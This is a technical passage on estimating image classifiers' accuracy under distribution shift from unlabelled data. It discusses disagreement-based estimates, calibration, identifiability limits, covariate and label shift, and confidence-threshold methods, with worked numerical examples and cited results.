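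All three calibration errors grew as the threshold rose on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, and they were larger overall on CINIC-10. Kirsch and Gal found the same pattern on ImageNet and PACS. For PACS, they trained the networks' last layer on photographs and tested the networks on art, cartoons and sketches. The pattern also appeared when they averaged the networks' probabilities instead of counting their predictions, although averaging gave better calibration. Some increase is unsurprising, since an ensemble has little room for calibration error on pictures that nearly every network classifies correctly. Even so, the results show that one cannot assume calibration measured on easy inputs will be the same on hard ones.

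The gap between test error and predicted error instead became almost flat, while test error rose nearly linearly with predicted error, offset by a roughly constant amount. Kirsch and Gal rule out a shortage of images with high predicted error, which would also flatten the curve. On CINIC-10, the first step contained 50,000 images, and each later step added about 10,000.

This result is consistent with the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on the gap between error and disagreement. A large calibration error allows a large gap but does not require one. However, the result weakens calibration as an explanation of why the gap is small. If good calibration kept error and disagreement close, the gap should have grown as calibration worsened, and it mostly did not. Something else must limit the gap, perhaps a cancellation between overconfidence and underconfidence like the one in the fox example.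 The experiment slightly strengthens the evidence for the regularity that Jiang and colleagues observed, since error kept tracking disagreement on harder pictures. But the cause of the regularity is not established, so it is hard to say where it will stop holding.

### When past calibration is evidence

In the published version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues concede that verifying calibration takes labelled test data. According to Kirsch and Gal, they added this caveat after reviewing a preprint of the critique. Jiang and colleagues also offer the partial defence that it seems one may be able to take calibration for granted when source and target are the same.

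This defence is reasonable in principle. An argument is circular in a damaging way when the only way to find out whether a premise is true is to establish the conclusion first. Premises that jointly guarantee the conclusion are not enough, since every valid argument has them. Suppose someone reads 20 degrees on a thermometer. The reading, together with the premise that the thermometer is accurate now, entails that the temperature is 20 degrees. The inference is good because the thermometer has matched other thermometers in the past and the physics of its design is well understood, and neither kind of support requires a separate measurement of today's temperature. However, a thermometer checked only at room temperature may be badly wrong in a furnace.

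Both measurement and theory could in principle support the calibration premise. So far its support comes mainly from past measurements, because there is no accepted theory of why ensembles of networks are calibrated. Jiang, Baek and Kolter call calibration a strong assumption for this reason. The value of the past measurements depends on how similar the new case is to the old ones.

The evidence for calibration is strongest when the group has already checked the same training procedure on a random labelled sample from the target distribution. But the group could have used that sample to measure the test error directly. The check saves labels only when the group relies on it again later, for instance if it retrains its networks every year and is willing to assume that neither the procedure nor the pictures have changed in ways that affect calibration.

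Someone who has used every label for training has to rely on evidence from other data sets. Jiang and colleagues found that disagreement and test error were approximately equal on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) had already published evidence, in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, that this does not hold for every image collection without a deliberate shift. They were studying disagreement because a company that retrains a model may not want its answers to change. For each of five collections, they trained ten networks on the same data, varying the starting weights, the order of the examples and the random alterations applied to the pictures. They then reported accuracy and disagreement on test pictures from the same collection. One of the five, iNaturalist, consists of photographs of plants and animals.

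| Collection | Test error | Disagreement | Error divided by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 1.00 |
| SVHN | 12.8% | 14.3% | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% | 1.58 |
| iNaturalist | 39.0% | 27.0% | 1.45 |

The equality holds well on the three datasets that Jiang and colleagues also used, but fails by 9 and 12 points on the two larger ones. By the theorem, gaps that large mean that the ensembles are not calibrated on those two datasets. Jiang and colleagues mostly studied networks that had fitted their training labels almost perfectly. Networks that fit theirs less closely may behave differently, but these figures do not establish the cause. Someone who had generalised from the three datasets of small images would have badly underestimated the error on the two larger ones.

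Past cases are an even weaker guide under distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained networks on the photographs in PACS. On the art images, the disagreement rate is 26.5% and the test error is 33.1%, a gap that might be tolerable. On the sketches, the same kind of networks disagree at almost the same rate, 25.0%, but their test error is 71.8%. Somebody who used labels to check the networks only on art would have gained false assurance about sketches. Avoiding this mistake would require knowing that networks trained on photographs share far more errors on sketches than on art, which is knowledge about labels.

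The evidence supports a weaker premise than exact calibration. For ResNets trained in the usual way on small pictures like those in CIFAR-10 and tested on pictures of the same kind, the error has usually been between 0.9 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. On such a task, a disagreement rate of 5% would suggest an error of roughly 4.5% to 6.5%. This inference is inductive and can be wrong, but it isn't circular. To make the same inference about the winter pictures, the group would need a comparable record of networks trained on one season and tested on another.

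### Changing disagreement without changing error

Relying on a record of past cases also assumes that the training procedure stays the same. Some changes to it still leave disagreement close to the test error. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.0% to 8.4% and the disagreement rate rose from 5.7% to 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, the error rose from 26.7% to 31.4% and disagreement from 26.8% to 32.2%. In both cases, disagreement and error rose by nearly the same amount.

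The simplest way to change disagreement while barely changing error is to remove randomness from training. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 under several conditions, and test error stayed between 8.2% and 8.4%. When starting weights and the order of examples both varied, two networks disagreed on 8.0% of pictures. With the same starting weights, disagreement fell to 5.7%. With the same order as well, it fell to zero on ordinary processors, because every run produced the same network. On graphics processors, where the arithmetic varies slightly from run to run, it was 3.7%. Someone who equated disagreement with error could therefore have reported an error of 8.0%, 5.7%, 3.7% or zero for networks that were almost equally accurate.

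Co-distillation is a more realistic case than comparing a network with an exact copy of itself. It trains two networks side by side and penalises differences between their predicted probabilities. Bhojanapalli and colleagues used it to make predictions more stable. They kept one network from each pair and measured disagreement between networks from separate runs, so the networks they compared had never trained together. The table shows how far test error and disagreement fell compared with ordinary training, in percentage points.

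| Collection | Fall in test error | Fall in disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| SVHN | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| iNaturalist | 0.6 | 5.3 |

Co-distillation made the networks somewhat more accurate, but it reduced disagreement much more. On ImageNet, disagreement fell by a quarter and error by about 3%. On CIFAR-100, the two rates had been almost identical, but after co-distillation disagreement was 17.7% and error was 23.4%. An engineer who still used disagreement to estimate error would have concluded that co-distillation had removed a third of the errors, when it had removed an eighth.

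Checking the calibration of the individual networks would not have exposed the problem. On CIFAR-100, co-distillation reduced the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 15.2 to 11.4 points, while the gap between disagreement and error grew. The theorem depends on the shares of predictions across all training runs, and these can become less accurate as probabilities even when each network's own confidence becomes better calibrated.

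There is also a theoretical reason to expect disagreement to depend on details of training. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses how much the predictions in an ensemble vary in two simplified settings. One is a linear model with more weights than training examples, which gradient descent fits to every example exactly. The examples determine some combinations of the weights, and the remaining combinations keep their random starting values. For a new input x, the variance of the predictions across runs is

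α²‖Px‖²,

where α sets the size of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that lies in directions the training examples leave undetermined. Doubling α quadruples the variance. The training labels do not appear in the formula at all, so replacing them with random numbers would ruin the predictions without changing how much they vary.

In the other setting, the training objective determines the predictions completely, so the variation between runs shrinks towards zero as training continues, however large the ensemble, while the uncertainty from limited data stays the same. Both results concern variation in numerical predictions, not how often classifiers choose different classes, and deep networks probably fall somewhere between the two settings. But the results prove that variation across runs can be almost any size for a given state of knowledge about the problem, so past calibration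 under one training procedure is weak evidence of calibration under another.

Some developers now train language models directly on agreement. When correct answers are unavailable, they can sample several answers from a model and reward it when the answers agree, or when an answer matches the majority. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested such rewards on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, which had to answer 64 ten-option exam questions by giving a single letter. The model could collapse into giving mostly the same letter for different questions. A bonus for varied answers prevented this only if it was large enough. In one set of runs with the majority reward, every run collapsed when the bonus was 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times. A model that gives the same letter to every question agrees with itself perfectly, but it is right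 only a tenth of the time if the correct answers are spread evenly over the ten letters.

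## What unlabelled data cannot determine about accuracy

One can assume something about how the target differs from the source instead of assuming that an ensemble is calibrated on the target. Such an assumption is strong enough if it makes accuracy on the target identifiable, meaning that the assumption and unlimited observable data together leave only one possible value for it. If more than one value remains, collecting more data of the same kind will not show which is correct.

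An evaluator estimating accuracy on the target can observe labelled source examples, unlabelled target inputs and the classifier's outputs. With unlimited data, the evaluator would know how often each input occurs with each label in the source, and how often each input occurs in the target. The evaluator would still not know how often each label goes with a given input in the target.

### An example with two inputs

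Suppose there are only two kinds of input, a and b, and two labels, 1 and 0. For the conservation group, a might be a picture that shows a bushy tail, b might be a picture that does not, and label 1 might mean "fox". In the source, a and b are equally common, and label 1 is correct for 90% of the a's and 20% of the b's. The classifier predicts 1 on a and 0 on b, so it is wrong on 10% of the a's and 20% of the b's, and its source error is 15%.

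In the target, 70% of inputs are a. Let u be the share of target a's with label 1, and v the share of target b's with label 1. The target error is

0.7(1 − u) + 0.3v.

The unlabelled target inputs determine the 0.7 and the 0.3 but give no information about u or v. The error is zero if u = 1 and v = 0, 100% if u = 0 and v = 1, and can take any value in between. In all these cases, the classifier predicts 1 on 70% of inputs. Its confidence on each input and its rate of agreement with any given network also stay the same, because all of these depend only on the inputs.

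### The identifiability theorem

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this obstacle is general. Suppose we know the exact source distribution of inputs and labels and the exact target distribution of inputs. We can then identify the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if our assumptions fix the probability of each label given each target input.

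If only one set of label probabilities is possible, we can calculate the probability that the classifier is wrong on each target input and average these probabilities to get its error rate.

For the other direction, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities, p and p′, both fit the data and the assumptions, and that they differ on inputs that make up a positive share of the target. The proof constructs a classifier whose accuracy depends on which set is true:

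1. Take any input on which p and p′ differ. The probabilities of all labels sum to one under both, so at least one label is less probable under p than under p′. Let the classifier predict that label.
2. On this input, the classifier is wrong more often if p is true than if p′ is true.
3. On inputs where p and p′ agree, let the classifier predict anything. Its error there is the same in both cases.
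4. Averaged over the target, its error is therefore higher under p than under p′.

The data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine this classifier's accuracy. Garg and colleagues prove this for two classes, but the argument works for any number.

The theorem concerns arbitrary classifiers, but a particular classifier's accuracy can be identifiable under weaker assumptions. A classifier that always predicts 1 is wrong exactly when the label is 0, so the overall label frequencies determine its error. Calibration on the target likewise determines the average accuracy of an ensemble's members without determining the label probabilities for every input. Garg and colleagues' estimation method, average thresholded confidence, also depends on a relation between one model's confidence and its errors.

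### Covariate shift and label shift

The two most common assumptions about the shift itself do fix the label probabilities. Both lead to estimates that reweight the mistakes in the labelled source data. Let r(x, y) be the probability of input x with label y in the target, divided by its probability in the source. If every pair that occurs in the target also occurs in the source, then

target error = E_source[r(x, y) · 1{f(x) ≠ y}],

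where the last factor is 1 when the classifier f is wrong and 0 otherwise. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, use this identity to show that a large shift can be harmless. Only the weights on the classifier's mistakes matter, so a shift that moves inputs away from the mistakes raises accuracy, however large it is.

In the two-input example, the mistakes are the a's with label 0 (5% of the source) and the b's with label 1 (10%). The target error is therefore 5% × r(a, 0) + 10% × r(b, 1), and each assumption determines the weights r(a, 0) and r(b, 1).

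Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given the input stays the same, and r depends only on the input:

target error = E_source[(p_t(x) / p_s(x)) · 1{f(x) ≠ y}].

Here p_s and p_t are probabilities in the source and the target. The support condition is that any input possible in the target is also possible in the source. The weight is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for a and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for b, so the target error is 1.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 13%.

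Under label shift, the distribution of inputs given each label stays the same, and r depends only on the label:

target error = E_source[(p_t(y) / p_s(y)) · 1{f(x) ≠ y}].

The support condition is that every label in the target also occurs in the source. This formula also needs the target's label frequencies, which nobody has observed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover them from the classifier's predictions. In the source, 55% of inputs have label 1. The classifier predicts 1 for 81.8% of these (45/55) and for 11.1% of those with label 0 (5/45). Label shift leaves both rates unchanged. If q is the share of label 1 in the target, where 70% of predictions are 1, then

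0.818q + 0.111(1 − q) = 0.7,

which gives q = 83.3%. The weights are 0.833/0.55 = 1.51 for label 1 and 0.167/0.45 = 0.37 for label 0, and the target error is 0.37 × 5% + 1.51 × 10% = 17%.

With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations. The system has a unique solution if the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class, is invertible. The classifier does not need to be accurate or calibrated, but the method fails if the classifier cannot distinguish two classes at all, and needs much more data if the classifier barely distinguishes them.

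| Assumption | Target a's with label 1 | Target b's with label 1 | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 90% | 20% | 13% |
| Label shift | 97.3% | 50.5% | 17% |
| None, best case | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| None, worst case | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Garg and colleagues conclude that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Even if we know that the shift in the example is either a covariate shift or a label shift, the data are the same in both cases, so any method returns the same estimate for both and must be wrong in at least one. An estimate of 15% would be only 2 points off in either case, but this depends on having ruled out every other possibility. Without any assumption, every estimate could be off by at least 50 points.

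The problem remains even when an exact prediction isn't required. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that return a list of plausible labels and must include the true one at a chosen rate for every class. Returning every label would meet this requirement, but the list would be useless. They construct two target distributions that look the same without labels, and prove that any rule that meets the requirement on both must return unnecessarily long lists on one of them.

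### Causal stories and what can refute them

Which assumption is plausible depends on how the data arise. Label shift fits cases where the label causes the input. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak can change how common a disease is without changing its symptoms. Lipton and colleagues explain how the covariate shift assumption would fail here. If the only input is whether a patient coughs, a larger share of coughing patients have pneumonia during a pneumonia epidemic, so the probability of the label given the input changes.

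Covariate shift fits cases where the inputs cause the label. For example, if inactivity makes customers more likely to cancel a subscription, and this effect is stable, then a rise in the number of inactive customers is a covariate shift. Covariate shift and label shift can also occur together. If each input has only one possible label, the probability of the label given the input cannot change, even when the label causes the input.

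Animals cause what appears in camera pictures, so label shift would be the natural assumption for the conservation group if winter changed only how common each species is. But winter also brings snow and white coats, which change what pictures of each species look like. Knowing the direction of causation is therefore not enough to justify assuming label shift, which also requires each species to produce the same kinds of pictures as before.

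Unlabelled data can sometimes refute label shift. In the two-input example, a makes up 81.8% of the inputs with label 1 and 11.1% of those with label 0. Under label shift, the target must be a mixture of these two groups, so the share of a's must lie between 11.1% and 81.8%. A target with 90% a's would prove that more than the label frequencies had changed. This requirement is much more restrictive when there are many kinds of input and few labels. Meeting it doesn't confirm label shift, because a target with 70% a's meets it but could still be the result of covariate shift.

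Covariate shift is harder to refute, because any target frequencies of a and b are compatible with the source's label probabilities. Unlabelled inputs can only show that the support condition fails, which happens when the target contains kinds of input that never occur in the source. Refuting covariate shift itself requires target labels. In the example, covariate shift implies that 20% of target b's have label 1, while label shift implies about 50%.

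A change in the labels alone cannot be detected from the inputs. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic that a monitoring system computes from them. This applies to the alarm that Nguyen and colleagues designed for models that classify rows of tables. The alarm retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some labelled source examples, and it goes off if this is unusually easy. They prove a limit on how often it goes off when the inputs have not shifted. If the limit is 5% and every label flips while the inputs stay the same, the alarm still goes off for at most 5% of batches, although a previously perfect two-class classifier would now be wrong every time. *Continual Visual Learning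 under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for images, but notes that other information can still reveal such a change. For instance, staff might announce that they now count wildcats as cats.

### Why covariate shift may not help with finite data

The identifiability theorem assumes perfect knowledge of two distributions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had already studied what is possible with finite samples. They asked when an algorithm can learn a good classifier for the target from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They considered three assumptions:

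1. The source and target inputs have similar distributions, as measured by the regions on which the available classifiers can disagree.
2. At least one available classifier has low error on both source and target.
3. The shift is a covariate shift.

Earlier work had shown that the first two assumptions together are sufficient. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift combined with only one of them is not sufficient, regardless of the algorithm or sample size.

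One construction places the inputs at closely spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points. Each available classifier predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it, so these classifiers can hardly distinguish the two sets of inputs. The target labels could be all 0 or all 1. Both cases satisfy covariate shift, because no input occurs in both distributions with different label probabilities. A learning algorithm receives the same data in both cases, so its error rates in the two cases sum to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or higher. Accuracy estimation fails for the same reason, since a classifier that always predicts 0 is perfect in one case and always wrong in the other.

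This construction violates the support condition, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving the missing inputs a tiny probability in the source would satisfy it. Reweighting would then be correct with unlimited data, but a sample of realistic size would probably contain none of those inputs.

They also show that reweighting can make a classifier worse. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. The best cut-off classifier for the unweighted source data predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it. The best one for source data reweighted to resemble the target predicts 1 above 0.9. If covariate shift holds, the target labels are 1, and reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to zero. If the target labels are 0, reweighting raises the error from zero to 100%. The algorithm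 has the same data in both cases.

Ben-David and Urner's later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, is slightly more encouraging. They prove that even under very strong assumptions, the total sample size needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are cheaper to collect. Unlabelled data are therefore useful once an assumption connects them to the labels.

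### Weaker assumptions

Labels and inputs often shift together in ways that neither standard assumption covers. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few input features may change together, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and the shifted features, stays the same. In the paper's example, a model predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state, those who leave look the same as before, and so do those who stay.

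If it is known which feature shifts, the estimate is an extension of the one for label shift. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) works this out for label shift within known groups, which could be the states in this example. For two classes, the target error is

Σ p_t(g) · [π_g · (1 − TPR_g) + (1 − π_g) · FPR_g],

where the sum runs over the groups g. The evaluator can count the share of each group in the target, p_t(g), directly. The classifier's rates of correct and false alarms, TPR_g and FPR_g, come from labelled source data. The share of positive labels in the group, π_g, comes from the unlabelled target data, as in ordinary label shift.

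Chen and colleagues prove that the target is identifiable even when nobody knows which features shift, provided the remaining features distinguish the labels well enough. The distributions of those features for the different labels must be linearly independent, so that no label's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. This must hold for the features that remain after removing both the true set of shifted features and any rival set of the same size. If more than half the features may shift, there may be none left, and the theorem no longer applies. On data sets with naturally occurring shifts, their method reduced the error of performance estimates by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

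*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) shows that every target satisfies this assumption if all features may shift. Allowing more features to shift makes the assumption more likely to be true but less informative about accuracy. If the source and target have no inputs in common, the assumption again rules nothing out, so a support condition is needed here too. Tasche also found inconsistencies in the original estimation algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution.

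Source labels can also be incomplete. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) shows that under covariate shift, the target error can still be identified by multiplying the usual weight by the inverse of the probability that a source example has a label. This works only if, among applicants with the same inputs, the bank's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay.

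One can also assume that the label probabilities change by a limited amount, rather than not at all. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, do this for hospitals that must choose between two models before they know their own patients' outcomes. They assume that for patients with the same predictions, the odds of survival differ between source and target by at most a chosen factor, and calculate the range of possible differences between the models' errors.

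In the two-input example, if the odds of label 1 can change by a factor of up to 1.22 in either direction, the target error is between 10.9% and 15.4%. Label shift multiplies these odds by 4.08 for both inputs, and raising the limit to 4.08 to include it widens the error range to between 3.6% and 37%. Choi and colleagues point out that the target predictions alone cannot determine the right limit.

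*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on language models that stand in for consumers in surveys, suggests choosing the limit from past experience. It cites a 2025 finding by Jin and colleagues that changes in the outcomes for given inputs are typically no larger than changes in the inputs. This finding is useful evidence, but treating it as a strict rule would mean assuming that the labels cannot change when the inputs don't, which unlabelled data cannot check.

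### When the data themselves are faulty

The recorded inputs can also change because the system that records them has broken. Suppose that in the two-input example the world stays the same, but a software fault records 40% of the b's as a's. The recorded share of a's again rises from 50% to 70%. The false a's make up 20% of all inputs, and the classifier is wrong on the 80% of them that have label 0. Errors on recorded a's now make up 21% of all inputs, and errors on recorded b's make up 6%. The target error is therefore 27%, compared with 13% under covariate shift and 17% under label shift.

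*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem with data from a music streaming service and a model that predicts which users will cancel. In one scenario, the population contained more light listeners. In another, the system failed to match half the users to their listening records and entered zero activity for them. A third scenario combined the two.

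They tried two estimation methods. Importance weighting, the method used for covariate shift, reweights old users to match the new activity levels. Optimal transport pairs each new user with an old one and keeps the old user's label, which assumes that only the recorded values have changed. The table shows each method's average absolute error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

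| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption matched the cause of the shift, but otherwise did worse than assuming no change. Importance weighting failed on the faulty data because it treated active users with missing records as inactive, and inactive users cancel more often. When both causes were present, neither method did better than assuming no change.

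Leest and colleagues therefore propose recording which steps of the data system have failed, reproducing those faults in old labelled data, and accounting for population change separately. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments with simulated faults. The method requires information that the inputs alone do not contain, such as a log of which users the system failed to match.

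## Estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence

Suppose the conservation group has one network, unlabelled winter pictures and no record of what changed since summer. The easiest signal to use is the network's confidence. Several methods estimate accuracy from it, and they differ mainly in which relation between confidence and mistakes they assume stays the same between the source and the target.

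### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the mean confidence over the n target inputs:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ max_k p_k(x_i),

where p_k(x) is the probability that the network gives to class k on input x. Calibration on the target makes this estimate correct. Raw networks are often overconfident, so practitioners usually correct them first by temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers every confidence and leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Practitioners choose the T that best fits the labelled source data, so the estimate relies on calibration that they established on the source.

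Covariate shift, in which the label probabilities for each input stay the same, does not preserve that calibration. Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.8 on every picture, and is right on 90% of pictures taken in open ground and 70% of those taken in undergrowth. On a source with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 80% and it is perfectly calibrated. If only 20% of the target pictures come from open ground, its accuracy is

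0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%,

while its average confidence is still 80%. The pictures of each kind are exactly as hard as before, and only their shares have changed.

The estimate would have been right if the network's confidence had been 0.9 in open ground and 0.7 in undergrowth. In general, average confidence equals accuracy after a shift if the network is calibrated within every group whose share can change, and the shift changes only those shares. Each group then adds as much to average confidence as to accuracy, whatever the mix.

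With source labels, the evaluator can test calibration within any groups named in advance, such as combinations of camera, weather and time of day, although each group needs its own labelled sample. The evaluator needs target labels to check whether accuracy within each group stays the same on the target. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about the theory of learning under shift, whose guarantees need some control over how well one classifier can fit both the source and target labels. Evaluators generally can't estimate that without target labels.

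### How calibration changes under shift

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. When average confidence is used to estimate accuracy, the estimate's error is at most the expected calibration error, and equals it if the network is overconfident in every bin.

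*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of calibration methods under distribution shift. Researchers usually take its results to mean that networks calibrated on source data are rarely calibrated on a new target distribution. Garg and colleagues cite it for this when they criticise accuracy estimates that require calibration on the target.

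*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older image classifiers became much worse calibrated under severe shifts, while the calibration of current ones remained stable. On some real shifts, the current classifiers even had a lower calibration error than on the source data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. An additional experiment indicated that the gain came from pretraining rather than network size.

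Calibration error can be lower on the target than on the source even if confidence does not follow accuracy. A network with 85% accuracy and 75% average confidence on the source is underconfident by 10 points. If its accuracy falls to 75% on the target and its average confidence stays at 75%, the gap disappears.

Foundation models can also be badly calibrated. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested such models on satellite images, using temperature scaling fitted on clear images. Under heavy cloud, one model's calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can become less certain on unfamiliar inputs, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

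Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derived the change in calibration exactly for a simplified model. Graph neural networks classify items that are linked to one another, such as web users, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. Bahi considered two classes and a linear network calibrated on the source. If the size of the network's raw score is t, its confidence is σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). On the target, the probability that the prediction is right is σ(κt), with

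κ = (2h_t − 1)(1 + 4h_s(1 − h_s)ρ) / [(2h_s − 1)(1 + 4h_t(1 − h_t)ρ)].

Here h_s and h_t are the shares of links that join items of the same class in the source and the target, and ρ is the strength of the class signal in the features relative to the noise. If ρ = 1 and the share falls from 80% in the source to 60% in the target, κ is about 0.28, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right only 65% of the time. If the share rises, κ is above 1 and the network becomes underconfident. Extra noise in the features always causes overconfidence.

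In this model, a temperature of 1/κ restores calibration completely. To find it without target labels, Bahi picks the temperature at which average confidence equals the estimated target accuracy, so recalibration still requires solving the original problem of estimating accuracy. On five real graphs with added noise, a single temperature fitted with target labels brought the calibration error to 0.024 or less. A version that used label-free accuracy estimates was unreliable. On one graph, it estimated the accuracy at 81% when the true figure was 38%, and matching confidence to that estimate raised the calibration error from 0.085 to 0.432.

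### Correcting for known overconfidence

One can give up on calibration and assume only that miscalibration stays the same. The difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the measured source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence).

DoC implicitly assumes that average confidence exceeds accuracy by the same amount on both distributions. Suppose a network has 85% accuracy and 90% average confidence on the source, and 80% average confidence on the target. DoC estimates an accuracy of 75%, which is right if the network is still overconfident by 5 points. If its overconfidence has grown to 20 points, the true accuracy is 60%.

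When average confidence equals accuracy on the source, the correction is zero and DoC gives the same estimate as average confidence. Otherwise, each method can fail where the other succeeds. For the underconfident network whose accuracy fell from 85% to 75% while its confidence stayed at 75%, average confidence gives the right answer, but DoC gives 85% because it assumes the network is still underconfident by 10 points.

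A more detailed correction measures the source accuracy at each confidence level and weights these accuracies by how common each level is in the target. It allows any amount of miscalibration, provided that predictions at a given confidence are right equally often in the source and the target. In the example with open ground and undergrowth, this method, DoC and average confidence all return 80%. The example satisfies covariate shift, which Leest and colleagues note is a common assumption of methods for estimating performance. Covariate shift is not enough for methods that use only confidence, because inputs with the same confidence can differ in difficulty.

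### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts confident predictions instead of averaging confidence. It has three steps:

1. Give each prediction a score s(x). This can be the confidence, or the negative entropy Σ p_k log p_k, which also reflects how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes.
2. On labelled source data, choose the threshold t at which the share of inputs scoring below t equals the error rate: P_source(s(x) < t) = source error.
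3. Estimate the target error as the share of target inputs that score below the same threshold: P_target(s(x) < t).

If a network is wrong on 10% of source pictures, the threshold is the score that separates the lowest-scoring 10% from the rest. If 25% of winter pictures score below it, the estimated winter error is 25%.

ATC does not require calibration, because any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the estimate the same. It also does not require every low-scoring prediction to be wrong. ATC estimates the error by counting all predictions below the threshold, so it includes the right ones there and misses the wrong ones above. The estimate is correct exactly when these two groups are the same size. The choice of threshold guarantees this on the source, but not on the target. The table shows three sets of 1,000 pictures.

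| | Wrong, below threshold | Right, below threshold | Wrong, above threshold | ATC estimate of error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60 | 40 | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| Target, balance kept | 170 | 80 | 80 | 25% | 25% |
| Target, balance lost | 170 | 80 | 230 | 25% | 40% |

Without labels, the two targets look the same, since 250 pictures fall below the threshold in each. The assumption behind ATC is that the share of target inputs below the threshold chosen on source data equals the target error. As with the disagreement rate, simply adopting this assumption would be circular, so it needs support from a theory of the shift or a record of past cases.

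### A case in which ATC is provably right

Garg and colleagues give such a theory for a small model with two classes and two features. The first feature is spread evenly between γ and c for one class and between −c and −γ for the other, so its sign always reveals the class. The second feature is either +1 or −1 and usually matches the class, as a snowy background might usually accompany a hare. The shift changes only how often the second feature matches. The classifier takes a sum of the two features with fixed positive weights and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Its confidence grows with the sum's absolute value.

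Suppose the reliable feature has weight 1 and a size between 1 and 5, and the misleading feature has weight 2. When the features match, the weighted sum is between 3 and 7 in size, so the classifier is right and very confident. When they conflict, the sum is the reliable feature's size minus 2, so the classifier is wrong if that size is below 2, which happens in a quarter of conflicting cases.

If 10% of source inputs have conflicting features, the source error is 2.5%. ATC therefore sets its threshold at an absolute sum of 0.5, so that 2.5% of source inputs fall below it. These are the conflicting inputs whose reliable feature is between 1.5 and 2.5, a quarter of all conflicting inputs. The model classifies half of them correctly, and these offset the misclassified inputs whose reliable feature is between 1 and 1.5, which lie above the threshold.

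If 60% of target inputs have conflicting features, the error rises to 0.6 × 25% = 15%, and so does the share below the threshold. The shift affects both only by changing the share of conflicting inputs, so ATC stays correct for any such shift. Garg and colleagues prove this for every classifier of this kind that gives the reliable feature a positive weight. In their simulations, average confidence, DoC and the disagreement rate all failed because the classifier was poorly calibrated.

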